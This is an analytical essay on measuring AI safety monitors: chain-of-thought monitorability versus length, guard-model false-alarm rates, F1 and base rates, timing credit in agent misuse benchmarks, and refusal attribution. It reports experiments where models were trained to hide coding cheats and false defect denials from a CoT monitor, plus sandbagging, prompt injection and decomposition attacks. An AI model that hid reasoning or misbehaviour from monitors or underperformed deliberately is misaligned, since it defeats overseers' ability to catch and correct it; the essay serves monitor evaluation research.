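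Some of the tests plant a hint in the question, as many faithfulness studies do. Nobody can tell which individual runs the hint swayed, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway. If the hint raises the rate of that answer from p₀ to p₁, at least a share (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the runs with that answer must be due to the hint. The monitor gets a full TPR score if it flags at least that share of these runs, whichever ones it picks.

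A weak hint makes this very easy:

| Rate of hinted answer without hint → with hint | Share the monitor must flag | Score for flagging that share of all runs at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 31% | 3% (1 in 31) | 0.97 |
| 30% → 60% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% → 90% | 89% | 0.11 |

In the top row, a monitor that never reads the CoT gets an almost perfect score. A monitor would also get a perfect TPR on a verbose model that mentions the hint in passing once in 31 runs.

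Guan and colleagues now filter out most weak hints. They run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keep the question only if the hint's effect in 18 runs of each kind is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. They then calculate the score from the other 12 of each, so that chance results that helped a question pass the filter don't also affect the score.

The filter has already overturned one result. In a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), g-mean² appeared to fall late in a model's training, but Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. The older rule had kept questions where random variation looked like an effect, so the monitor lost points for not detecting it.

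The drawback is that few questions pass. With 18 runs of each kind, a hint has to raise the rate from 30% to about 61% to reach the threshold, so even the case in the middle row of the table would pass only about half the time. For three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, an average of 19–24% of AIME problems (competition mathematics) pass, along with 16–17% of GPQA questions (graduate-level science) and 3–5% of problems from the MATH dataset. The AIME scores would be based on about 20 problems, and the MATH scores would fall below the 10% minimum that Guan and colleagues set for reporting results.

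The questions that remain after filtering differ between models. The set could also vary with reasoning effort, if thinking longer makes a model harder to sway with a hint. A curve of g-mean² against CoT length might then compare short CoTs on one set of questions with long CoTs on another.

### What compression removes

Deliberately changing length is a cleaner way to study it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter CoTs. They rewarded correct answers and, when all eight attempts at a question were correct, penalised those longer than the median. On one set of GPQA questions, this cut the median CoT from 681 tokens to 315 after 100 training steps and 230 after 200.

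They then graded the CoTs with the rubrics of Emmons and colleagues and combined the two grades into one score, the geometric mean:

| Average score out of 4 | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions in 14 subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

Cutting about two thirds of the text lowers the score by less than a tenth, but some of the lost text is clearly useful. When asked which of ten statements about neural networks is true, the compressed model wrote only that "many are false" and picked the right one. A version with partly restored reasoning went through the alternatives one by one, which gives a reader something to check.

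Part of the drop may come from wrong answers, though. Emmons and colleagues grade a CoT only if its answer is correct, because a confused model tends to write a confused CoT. Anwar and colleagues average over all answers, and compression lowered the model's accuracy on AIME from 78% to 59%, so their later averages include many more wrong answers.

Anwar and colleagues' main interest is in restoring monitorability. They continue training with a reward for CoTs that make the model's own output easier to predict:

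r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

Here x is the prompt, z the CoT and o the output. The first term is the probability of the output given the CoT before it, and p̄ is the average of that probability over all the CoTs the model generated for the same prompt. Dividing by the output's length |o| keeps long outputs from getting a higher reward just for being long. The researchers concentrate training on the least informative CoTs. They also penalise changes in which outputs follow a given CoT, so that the model can't increase its reward by developing a private code.

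Starting from the 200-step model, this training recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. Anwar and colleagues compare that with a linear tradeoff, in which recovering 56% of the lost score would mean giving up 56% of the savings. But the first reasoning steps a compressed model restores are probably the most valuable, so even simply lengthening the chain of thought might beat that baseline.

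The paper's own 100-step model is a better comparison. Judging by the median lengths above, it keeps about 81% of the savings and avoids 44% of the loss. At roughly equal length, the special training avoids 56% of the loss, a difference of about 0.04 points on the four-point scale. Most of the recovery on GPQA seems to come simply from writing down more of the reasoning.

### Rewarding length alone

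To find out how much length contributes, Anwar and colleagues also trained models with a small reward for every token of CoT. The most informative comparison uses short Python problems and starts with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained to pass the tests it could see while hiding its cheating from a CoT monitor. Most of its programs failed tests it couldn't see, and the monitor, which read only the CoT, caught almost none of them.

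| Training | Average CoT length | Programs that cheat | Cheating caught (recall) | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53 | 86% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for length | 233 | 64% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative CoTs | 237 | 27% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| The same, without the penalty for changed outputs | 359 | 11% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The two models in the middle rows write CoTs of nearly equal length, but the share of cheating the monitor catches is almost ten times as high for one as for the other. Making the CoTs more than four times longer by itself added only 2.5 percentage points to that share. Even that gain may overstate the effect of length, because the length-rewarded model padded its CoTs by copying out its program, which let the monitor read the code. In a longer run of this control, copying accounted for almost all of the detections.

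The last row has the highest recall, the longest CoTs and the most false alarms. Multiplying the average rates gives it a g-mean² of about 0.44, against 0.36 for the row above, even though its monitor wrongly flags a fifth of the honest programs. The recall figures come from different sets of cheating programs, because each kind of training changed how often the model cheats. The cheating programs that remain may be easier or harder to catch.

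A customer-service test gives a similar result. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on documents that taught it to deny product defects and to expect a CoT monitor. The monitor initially caught 39.5% of the false denials. After the training for informative CoTs, it caught 93.1%, even though the CoTs were on average two tokens shorter. Rewarding length instead tripled the average CoT to 374 tokens, but the monitor still caught only 38.8%. The model rewarded for length had degenerated into writing long, repetitive procedures, and the researchers had to exclude 216 of its 800 runs because they never finished or exceeded 5,000 tokens.

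They also report that rewarding length didn't help on three sets of harmful requests, but this is weak evidence. They capped the reasoning at 500 tokens, and the starting model already used 482 on the HarmBench set, so the reward had little room to lengthen it. Better evidence from this experiment is that training for informative CoTs raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) from 63.8% to 74.6% while shortening the CoTs to 429 tokens.

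In the compression experiment, however, rewarding length restored the rubric score about as well as rewarding informative CoTs. One likely reason is that Anwar and colleagues combined the length reward with a reward for correct answers in that experiment, but used it alone in the coding and customer-service experiments. The correctness reward gives the model a reason to fill the extra space with reasoning instead of copied or repeated text. Another possible explanation is that the experiments measure different outcomes. The compression experiment uses a grader's opinion of the CoT, while the other two count caught misbehaviour. Adding the correctness reward to the coding experiment's length-only control would help separate these explanations.

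Longer CoTs don't always score higher, either. Dropping the penalty for changed outputs in the compression experiment increased the average CoT from 515 to 1,931 tokens, but the score fell from 3.47 to 3.25. The model's accuracy also fell from 47% to 27%, so the change damaged the model as well as making its CoT longer.

Length had a more obvious effect on another of their measures, the share of CoTs with at least one passage that noticeably changes the probability of the final answer. On a set of ethical questions, the training for informative CoTs raised this share from 15% to 18%. But the CoTs grew from 33 sentences to 61, and the density of such passages fell from 7.3% to 4.3%. A longer CoT has more chances to include at least one such passage, so the small rise isn't evidence of better reasoning. For the compressed model on GPQA, both the share and the density rose, which is more convincing,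 although the margins of error overlap.

### Comparing chains of thought of the same length

Anwar and colleagues also compared only those CoTs that fell within a shared range of lengths. For the coding problems the range was 61 to 150 tokens. For the others they took the middle half of each model's CoTs by length and kept the range where the two halves overlapped. "Before" and "after" refer to the training for informative CoTs:

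| Test | Tokens | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | 61–150 | Recall | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Customer service | 97–128 | Recall | 32.7% | 64.7% |
| GPQA, compressed model | 202–442 | Rubric score out of 4 | 3.40 | 3.50 |
| HarmBench | 120–369 | Balanced accuracy | 62.4% | 72.8% |
| StrongREJECT | 129–378 | Balanced accuracy | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 127–381 | Balanced accuracy | 63.3% | 70.2% |

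The advantage remains in every row. In the first row, the trained model's shorter CoTs are almost as revealing as its CoTs overall (32.0% against 37.4%). The customer-service row is based on only 34 false denials after training.

However, matching on length can create a mismatch in question difficulty. The compressed model usually writes less than the retrained one, so restricting both to the same range of lengths tends to keep the compressed model's longer CoTs and the retrained model's shorter ones. If models write more on harder questions, this compares the compressed model on hard questions with the retrained model on easy ones, which would exaggerate the training's benefit on GPQA. Comparing CoTs of similar length on the same question would avoid this but leave fewer pairs.

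Part of the length effect looks real, because longer CoTs can include reasoning that short ones leave out. Restoring that reasoning raised the rubric scores whether the researchers rewarded information or length combined with correct answers. Tokens that a model added only for length did almost nothing to expose hidden cheating or false denials.

A missing step doesn't always make a CoT harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow the CoT. Similarly, in the hypotenuse example, a CoT that goes straight to the square root of 25 gets only 2 out of 4 for coverage, but most monitors could easily fill in the rest. A drop in CoT coverage is more worrying when the monitor couldn't supply the missing steps.

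### Readers who can't ignore the padding

An ideal monitor could ignore filler, so extra text would never make it perform worse. Real monitors have limited ability, and *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* treats the gap between real and ideal monitors as a separate source of failure. Because of this gap, a monitor can miss evidence that the CoT contains.

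*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The study used explanations written for users, not CoTs, but the result is a reason to be careful with any measure that asks people how convincing or clear a CoT seems. Counting how often people catch a planted error would be safer.

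There is less evidence that long CoTs make weak monitors worse. Roytburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which verbosity hurt weak models doing oversight, and use it to justify their efficiency measure. Their own results partly conflict with that work. Transfer utility, on which wordy models rank high, helped to predict how well weak monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, though the link was weaker for questions that depend on facts. Both findings could be true if extra steps help weak monitors but repetition hurts them. One could test this directly by giving a monitor the same CoT with and without filler, then comparing its true and false positive rates.

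### When shorter reasoning is itself the problem

Newer models can often do more with less written reasoning, but this can't fully explain why GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports significantly lower monitorability than Sol "across most output token lengths", so the gap remains at equal lengths. The comparison uses a monitor that sees the model's actions as well as its CoT.

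Length may still be part of what makes a chain of thought easier to monitor. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the model's main advantage over a monitor is that it uses fewer thinking tokens and so leaves less evidence. Comparing two models at equal length removes that advantage, so it is the right way to test whether each token has become less revealing. But a company that wants to know how much its monitor will miss should compare the models at the lengths they actually write.

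The same issue affects CoT controllability, or how often a model can obey instructions about how to write its reasoning. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its CoT might be able to hide things in it. Short CoTs automatically score higher because they have fewer opportunities to break a rule. OpenAI therefore compared only CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, where Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this comparison understates the real difference, since Astra can also choose to write less.

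Anwar and colleagues instead adjusted for length with a formula. Earlier research had found that compliance falls with length roughly as L^−0.368, so they used this relationship to estimate each model's compliance at 681 tokens. Compressing GPT-OSS-120B had raised its compliance from 3.2% to 9.1%, and the adjustment lowered the second figure to 6.1%, so about half of the apparent increase in control was due to length. The unadjusted 9.1% is still the compressed model's actual compliance at the 230 tokens it writes.

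OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks controllability and a model's ability to solve problems without a CoT. It describes both as imperfect proxies, but concludes from them that models' CoTs will become harder to monitor as the models become more capable. If a model stops writing a step because it no longer needs to, dividing the monitorability score by CoT length, or comparing only CoTs of similar length, would hide the change that whoever runs the monitor needs to know about.

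## Do monitors that flag more really catch more?

A monitor that flags every case has perfect recall, as Sørbø and Ruocco point out in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023). But each extra alarm either gives someone another case to check or makes a program interrupt a person who did nothing wrong.

Guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, differ a lot in how readily they flag. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 examples, each with a prompt, a chain of thought and a final answer. The ShieldGemma guards and LlamaGuard-2 had false positive rates far above their miss rates (the share of unsafe texts labelled safe) on all three kinds of text. Six others, including WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3-8B, had the opposite problem. A few were balanced, such as PolyGuard-8B, which missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones.

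Wu and colleagues rank the guards by F1, which counts false alarms but can hide whether a guard errs more by raising them or by missing harm. On chains of thought, LlamaGuard-2 scores 63.7% and LlamaGuard-3-8B scores 63.1%, although one mostly raises false alarms and the other mostly misses harm.

### Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate

A monitor with a high false positive rate and few misses may be bad at telling safe text from unsafe text, or it may only have a low cut-off. To find out which, researchers adjust each monitor's cut-off until all of them flag the same share of harmless cases, then compare the share of harmful cases each one catches.

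*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four guard models and three monitors that read the protected model's activations. Each had a cut-off that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. Of 344 harmful requests that the protected model would answer in some form, the best single monitor missed 153, while the best pair, which raised an alarm if either monitor did, missed 108.

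The two monitors' false alarms also add up, giving the pair an FPR of 1.8%. When Karne allowed the best single monitor the same 1.8%, it missed 116. So 37 of the 45 extra catches came from allowing more false alarms, and only 8 came from having a second monitor. When Karne held every pair to a 1% FPR, none that used the either-monitor rule beat the best single monitor. Averaging the two monitors' scores beat it for one pair out of 21.

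The meaning of a fixed FPR depends on the harmless cases used to measure it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested two guards on ordinary harmless requests and on harmless requests chosen because they look harmful. Their results imply that WildGuard blocked about 13% of the ordinary requests and 78% of the harmful-looking ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1% and 10%. A paper that reports a 1% FPR therefore needs to describe the harmless requests used to measure it.

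Researchers should also choose the cut-off using different data from the final test, since otherwise they are picking the setting that happens to work best on that test. Some monitors can't reach a low FPR. If a monitor scores cases from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to a fifth of the harmless ones, no cut-off will flag only 1% of them.

### Why F1 depends on how common harm is

If a share π of the test cases are harmful, then:

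F1 = 2π × recall / (π + π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Recall and FPR describe how the monitor treats each kind of case, but π describes the test set. The table compares a broad guard (95% recall, 20% FPR), a narrow guard (60% recall, 1% FPR) and a rule that flags everything:

| F1 when the harmful share is | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad guard | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Narrow guard | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
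| Flag everything | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The broad guard has the higher F1 when half the cases are harmful and a much lower F1 than the other guard when few are, although neither guard has changed. Test sets for guards usually contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic does, because researchers need enough examples to measure recall. F1 on a balanced test set therefore favours guards that flag too much.

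In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 46% of the chains of thought are unsafe. The best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, catches 86% of the unsafe chains and wrongly flags 16% of the safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.84. If only 1% of the chains were unsafe and its error rates stayed the same, its F1 would be 0.10, and about 95% of its alarms would be false.

Flagging every chain of thought in the benchmark would give an F1 of 0.63. Six of the 18 guards score lower, and two more are within a point of it. One of the six is WildGuard, which misses a lot of unsafe text but seldom flags safe text, and I doubt many operators would replace it with a rule that flags everything.

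### False alarms add up over long transcripts

Length affects hallucination detectors too. A monitor that checks every step of an agent's work is more likely to flag long transcripts because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose that chance is 0.1% per step and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 100 steps and 63% for 1,000. To keep it at 1% for a 1,000-step transcript, the per-step rate would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

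Real false alarms tend to cluster in transcripts with a lot of suspicious-looking material, so the total usually grows more slowly than this. But the calculation shows how a useless monitor can look good. If the harmful transcripts in a test have 1,000 steps and the harmless ones have 100, a monitor that raises alarms at random will have a recall of 63% at an FPR of 9.5%.

Whether to report false alarms per step or per transcript depends on what an alarm does. Reviewers who oversee a million harmless steps a day would get about 1,000 false alarms whether those steps came from 10,000 short transcripts or 1,000 long ones. But if every alarm stops the agent, false alarms would interrupt 63% of the long transcripts.

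Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a detector unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, build this accumulation into their method. Their detector reads a model's activations while it writes and estimates a hazard q for each token. The total risk after t tokens is:

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

This is the false-alarm formula with a hazard that can vary. The risk can never fall, and a constant hazard of 0.1% would push it past the alarm threshold of 0.5 after 693 tokens, whatever the text was about. Training counteracts this because the detector learns from the final risk of each complete response, so it has to keep its hazards very low on long safe responses.

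Garg and colleagues compare it with an earlier detector, Kelp, that scores each token separately. They judge finished responses by Kelp's score at the last token, and responses in progress by its highest score so far. The table shows both detectors' FPRs on responses from three models to two sets of prompts (one of which shares its name with the WildGuard guard):

| | Kelp, finished response | Kelp, at any token | TRACE, finished response | TRACE, at any token |
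|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard prompts | 2.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama, WildGuard prompts | 3.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| InternLM, WildGuard prompts | 3.7% | 6.7% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen, S-Eval prompts | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama, S-Eval prompts | 7.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| InternLM, S-Eval prompts | 3.6% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

Checking at every token instead of once raises Kelp's FPR in every row, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9. TRACE doesn't show this pattern, probably because its training penalises high total risk on safe responses.

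An average FPR can still hide an effect of length, so Garg and colleagues also split the harmful responses and the safe responses into fifths by length. They set each detector's cut-off to give an FPR of at most 5% on separate data. Three models, two sets of prompts and five length groups gave 30 comparisons. TRACE had higher recall than Kelp in 24 and tied in two, and its FPR was equal or lower in 22. Its advantage therefore isn't confined to one range of lengths.

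On S-Eval, however, both detectors made more than half of their false positives on the longest fifth of safe responses, so each detector's false positive rate was more than four times as high on those responses as on the rest.

Accumulation may be part of the reason, but the content of the responses probably also matters. Between 50% and 85% of the safe responses on S-Eval are refusals, depending on the model, compared with 23–31% on the WildGuard prompts. Refusals are usually short and easy to recognise as safe. The longest safe responses are more likely to discuss a sensitive subject in detail. When Garg and colleagues examined TRACE's false positives for Qwen on the WildGuard prompts, they often found instructional or fictional framing that also appears in harmful responses. Running the detectors on only the first few hundred tokens of the long responses would help separate the two explanations.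 If most of the false alarms disappeared, accumulation would be the more likely cause.

### Credit for an alarm at the right time

In a long transcript, a monitor can also get credit for a flag that has little to do with the harm. Ordinary recall counts a harmful transcript as caught if the monitor flags any part of it, including a harmless step near the start or a step after the harm has occurred.

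Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, count an alarm only if it falls inside a labelled harm window. They define three points in a transcript:

- **Evidence onset (E):** the first message in which the agent commits to doing anything harmful.
- **Goal onset (O):** the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal.
- **Execution onset (O_exec):** the first tool call at or after O, which carries out that goal.

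The harm window runs from E to O_exec. Interval credit is the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor's *first* alarm falls inside this window. In their example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, commits to mailing the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 67, and mails them at message 68. A first alarm from message 25 to message 68 would count, but one at message 1 or message 71 would not. Ordinary recall also counts transcripts whose first alarm comes before or after the window.

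Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of misuse. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent separately. In a prompt injection attack, the harmful instruction arrives in the output of a tool, such as an email the agent reads. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations: 14 prompted language models, Qwen3Guard, and Llama Guard 4 with two different policies. They chose cut-offs with an FPR of at most 10%. These are results for four of the prompted monitors, all using the same Gemma model:

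| What the monitor judges | AUROC, decomposition | Recall, decomposition | Interval credit, decomposition | AUROC, injection | Interval credit, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, seeing only the current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The intent of all the requests so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – |
| The agent's action, seeing the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
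| Suspicious quotes picked out by another model | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

The monitor that judges the requests has the highest AUROC and recall on decomposition attacks but the lowest interval credit in the table. It performs close to chance on injection attacks, where its FPR is at least 63% at every cut-off.

Almost all of the gap between recall and interval credit on decomposition attacks comes from early alarms. These score zero, but some may be more useful than that. The monitor that judges requests often flags the user's message just before the agent commits to something harmful, and correcting for this makes it comparable to the one that judges actions using the whole conversation. When Pramod and colleagues allowed alarms up to four messages early, interval credit rose by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five monitors they compared. They penalise early alarms because stopping an agent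 before it has done anything wrong is disruptive. That seems fair for an alarm at message 1, but an operator might be happy with one at message 24.

The position of the window is also uncertain. Language models chose the evidence onsets for decomposition attacks, and when two models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message in 67.5% of them. The interval credits above are also somewhat inflated, because Pramod and colleagues chose the best cut-off on the test data. Choosing it on separate data lowered the Gemma monitors' interval credit on decomposition attacks by about 0.12 on average.

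Window width is also a size confound, because a wider window is easier to hit. The median window is 10 messages for decomposition attacks and 2 for injection attacks. If a monitor flagged every harmful transcript but placed the flag on a random message, then in a 70-message transcript it would hit a 10-message window 14% of the time and a 2-message window 3% of the time. Interval credit therefore needs a random baseline like this one before it is compared across attacks or datasets.

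The monitors that judge actions do much better on the narrow windows, which makes the results more striking because a narrow window should be harder to hit. Pramod and colleagues describe the injection task as simpler because its window is narrow. A likelier reason it is simpler is that nothing harmful happens before the window in those transcripts, so there is less to set off an early alarm.

They also built 1,644 controls, each of which copies a harmful transcript up to some point and then has the agent refuse to continue. This is a strong test because the copied part has the same length and subject in both versions. When the agent refused at the evidence onset, before doing anything harmful, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of the controls on most models, compared with a limit of 10% on the ordinary harmless transcripts. The monitors seem to react partly to how harmful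 a conversation sounds, although an operator who wants to know about users with harmful aims might not call these false alarms.

### An older version of the same mistake

Researchers who look for faults in sensor data have already had trouble with a metric that gave too much credit for a hit in a wide window. A fault can last for hundreds or thousands of consecutive readings, but one alert during that time may be enough for an engineer to act. The field therefore adopted point adjustment, a rule that counts every reading in a fault as detected if the detector flags any of them. Researchers then calculate F1 over all the readings.

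Point adjustment can greatly increase a monitor's F1 score. *Navigating the Metric Maze* gives an example with one long fault and two short alarms, only one of which falls within the fault. The adjustment raises F1 from 0.17 to 0.95. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that a detector can score very well under this rule by guessing. If it flags each moment at random with probability p, it detects a fault of length L with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is also its chance of raising at least one false alarm in L normal moments. Suppose faults take up 5% of the time, each lasts 1,000 moments, and the detector flags 0.5% of moments at random. It will detect about 99% of the faults and get a point-adjusted F1 of about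 0.95. If each fault lasts 90 moments instead, the best flagging rate gives an F1 of only about 0.76.

Kim and colleagues then compared random scores with seven published methods:

| Dataset | Random scores, point-adjusted F1 | Best of seven methods, point-adjusted F1 | Random scores, ordinary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 |
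| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 |

Random scores beat every method on four of the five datasets. The exception, SMD, has the shortest faults, with an average length of 90.

The scores in the last column are almost the same as those of a rule that flags every moment. On MSL, the seven methods have an ordinary F1 of 0.190 to 0.217, barely better than that rule, even though the best of them has a point-adjusted F1 of 0.927.

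Researchers have proposed many fixes. Kim and colleagues' own fix, PA%K, credits the whole fault only if the detector flags more than K% of it. On the SWaT data, averaged over all values of K, a trained model gets 0.88 and random anomaly scores get 0.41. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead gives less credit for a fault the later the detector finds it. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 metrics and finds that they differ by up to a factor of ten in how well they separate real detectors from random ones.

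In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) checked 37 metrics against nine formal requirements, such as giving higher scores for fewer false alarms and earlier detection. No metric met all nine, so they designed two that do. One requirement is that a second alarm during the same fault should lower the score, which makes sense if each alarm needs a separate investigation but less sense if an operator can group them.

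The repairs have a weakness of their own, which involves the number of attempts. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested the newer metrics on 250 data series and counted how often random scores got within 10% of the best of six real detectors. With one attempt per series, this happened on at most 11% of them for any metric. But if somebody makes several random attempts and reports only the best, some of the metrics fail:

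| Metric | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 (gives credit for alarms near a fault) | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUPRC | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% |

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) usually stays low even for the best of many random detectors, because a random detector's precision is close to the share of moments that are faulty, typically 0.34% in these series. Random AUROCs are centred near 0.5 but vary a lot when a series has only one fault, so the best of many can be high. One of Lyu's five other benchmarks was an exception to the AUPRC result when the number of attempts was large.

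Interval credit protects against guessing better than point adjustment does. Only the first alarm counts, so a monitor that flags constantly will usually flag too early, and the limit on the false positive rate rules out most random flagging. Best-of-many reporting can still inflate scores, for example when researchers try 50 prompts for a monitor and publish the one that scores highest.

### Who gets the credit for a refusal?

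Models already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor can also raise its recall by flagging requests that the model it protects would have refused anyway. Flagging these makes the monitor look effective but prevents little additional harm.

Karne measured this by giving 647 harmful requests to a Gemma model without a guard. In the version of the test where the model was most willing to answer, it answered 340 of them at least once in eight attempts and refused the other 307 every time. Karne then calculated each monitor's recall separately for the two groups, at the same 1% FPR:

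| Monitor | All requests | Requests the model refuses | Requests the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor catches more of the requests that the model refuses than of those it answers, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. About 80 of Llama Guard 3's catches are requests the model would have refused anyway, and about 14 are requests it would have answered.

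The split also changes the ranking. The last three monitors, which read the model's activations, all have higher overall recall than Qwen3Guard but lower recall on the requests that the model answers. This isn't surprising, since they rely on the same model whose mistakes they are supposed to catch. The problem doesn't show up in AUROC either, which is 0.92 for the attention probe and 0.85 for Qwen3Guard.

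Flagging more narrows the gap between the two recalls but doesn't close it. When Karne raised the permitted FPR from 0.1% to 10%, the average ratio for the four guard models fell from 3.5 to 1.7. Even at 10%, the guards missed more than a third of the 344 requests that the model would answer in some form.

Karne argues that a guard adds nothing by catching a request the model would refuse. That is true for one request to one model, but it may be too strict as a general rule. The same guard may protect other models that refuse less, and an operator may want to know which users keep making harmful requests. Recall on all harmful requests and recall on those the model would not refuse are therefore both worth reporting.

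The opposite error is to credit a guard with refusals that the model produced. If a system with a guard refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, some of those refusals may be the model's. Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of refusal with data that most experiments already store. Their guard returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, and the model never sees that request. They count exact copies of the message as the guard's refusals and use a judge model to identify the protected model's refusals among the other responses.

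In one study, a guard's share of the refusals was 0%, 41–45% or 99% in three test set-ups that would look the same in a results table. In the 41–45% case, the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44. In the 99% case, the test gave the guard information that it wouldn't have in real use. In another comparison, two guards protected the same model, and the complete systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The first system's guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals, while the second system's guard produced none of its 91.

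A guard's share of the refusals can overstate how many it adds. The guard acts first, so its share includes requests that the model would also have refused. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests on its own, and a guard blocks 60, including 55 that the model would have refused. Together they refuse 85, so the guard's share is 60 out of 85, or 71%, even though adding it produced only five more refusals.

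Finding that number requires running the model without the guard on the same requests. Zhang and colleagues do this as a separate comparison, and Karne's split by what the model answers serves the same purpose. The harmless requests need the same comparison, because a guard that adds five refusals of harmful requests may also add refusals of harmless ones that the model would have answered.

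## Does answer length explain the scores of hallucination detectors?

A hallucination is a claim in a model's answer that is false or that the model's source material doesn't support. A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be wrong, often from signs that the model was uncertain. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. People can rarely check thousands of answers, so researchers usually use a second automatic method to label each one right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. If the detector and the labeller are both more likely to mark long answers as wrong, they will tend to agree, and the detector can do well on the test without using the content of the answers.

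### A detector that sees only length

Suppose a model gives 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and 20 of each are wrong. The labeller marks every short answer correctly. Among the long answers, it marks all 20 wrong ones as wrong, but also 40 of the 80 correct ones. It therefore marks 60% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones as wrong, although the true error rate is 20% for both.

A detector that uses only length, like the one in the earlier transcript example, flags 60 of the 80 answers labelled wrong (75%) and 40 of the 120 labelled right (33%). Its AUROC against these labels is (1 + 0.75 − 0.33) / 2, or about 0.71. It would be 0.5 if the labels reflected whether the answers were actually correct.

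A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a lower measured AUROC than the useless detector. Half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and the detector would not tend to score those higher than other right answers. Its measured AUROC would therefore be the average of 0.80 and 0.50, or 0.65.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the general case. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that are right, and b the share labelled wrong that are wrong. If the labeller's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their result simplifies to:

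measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

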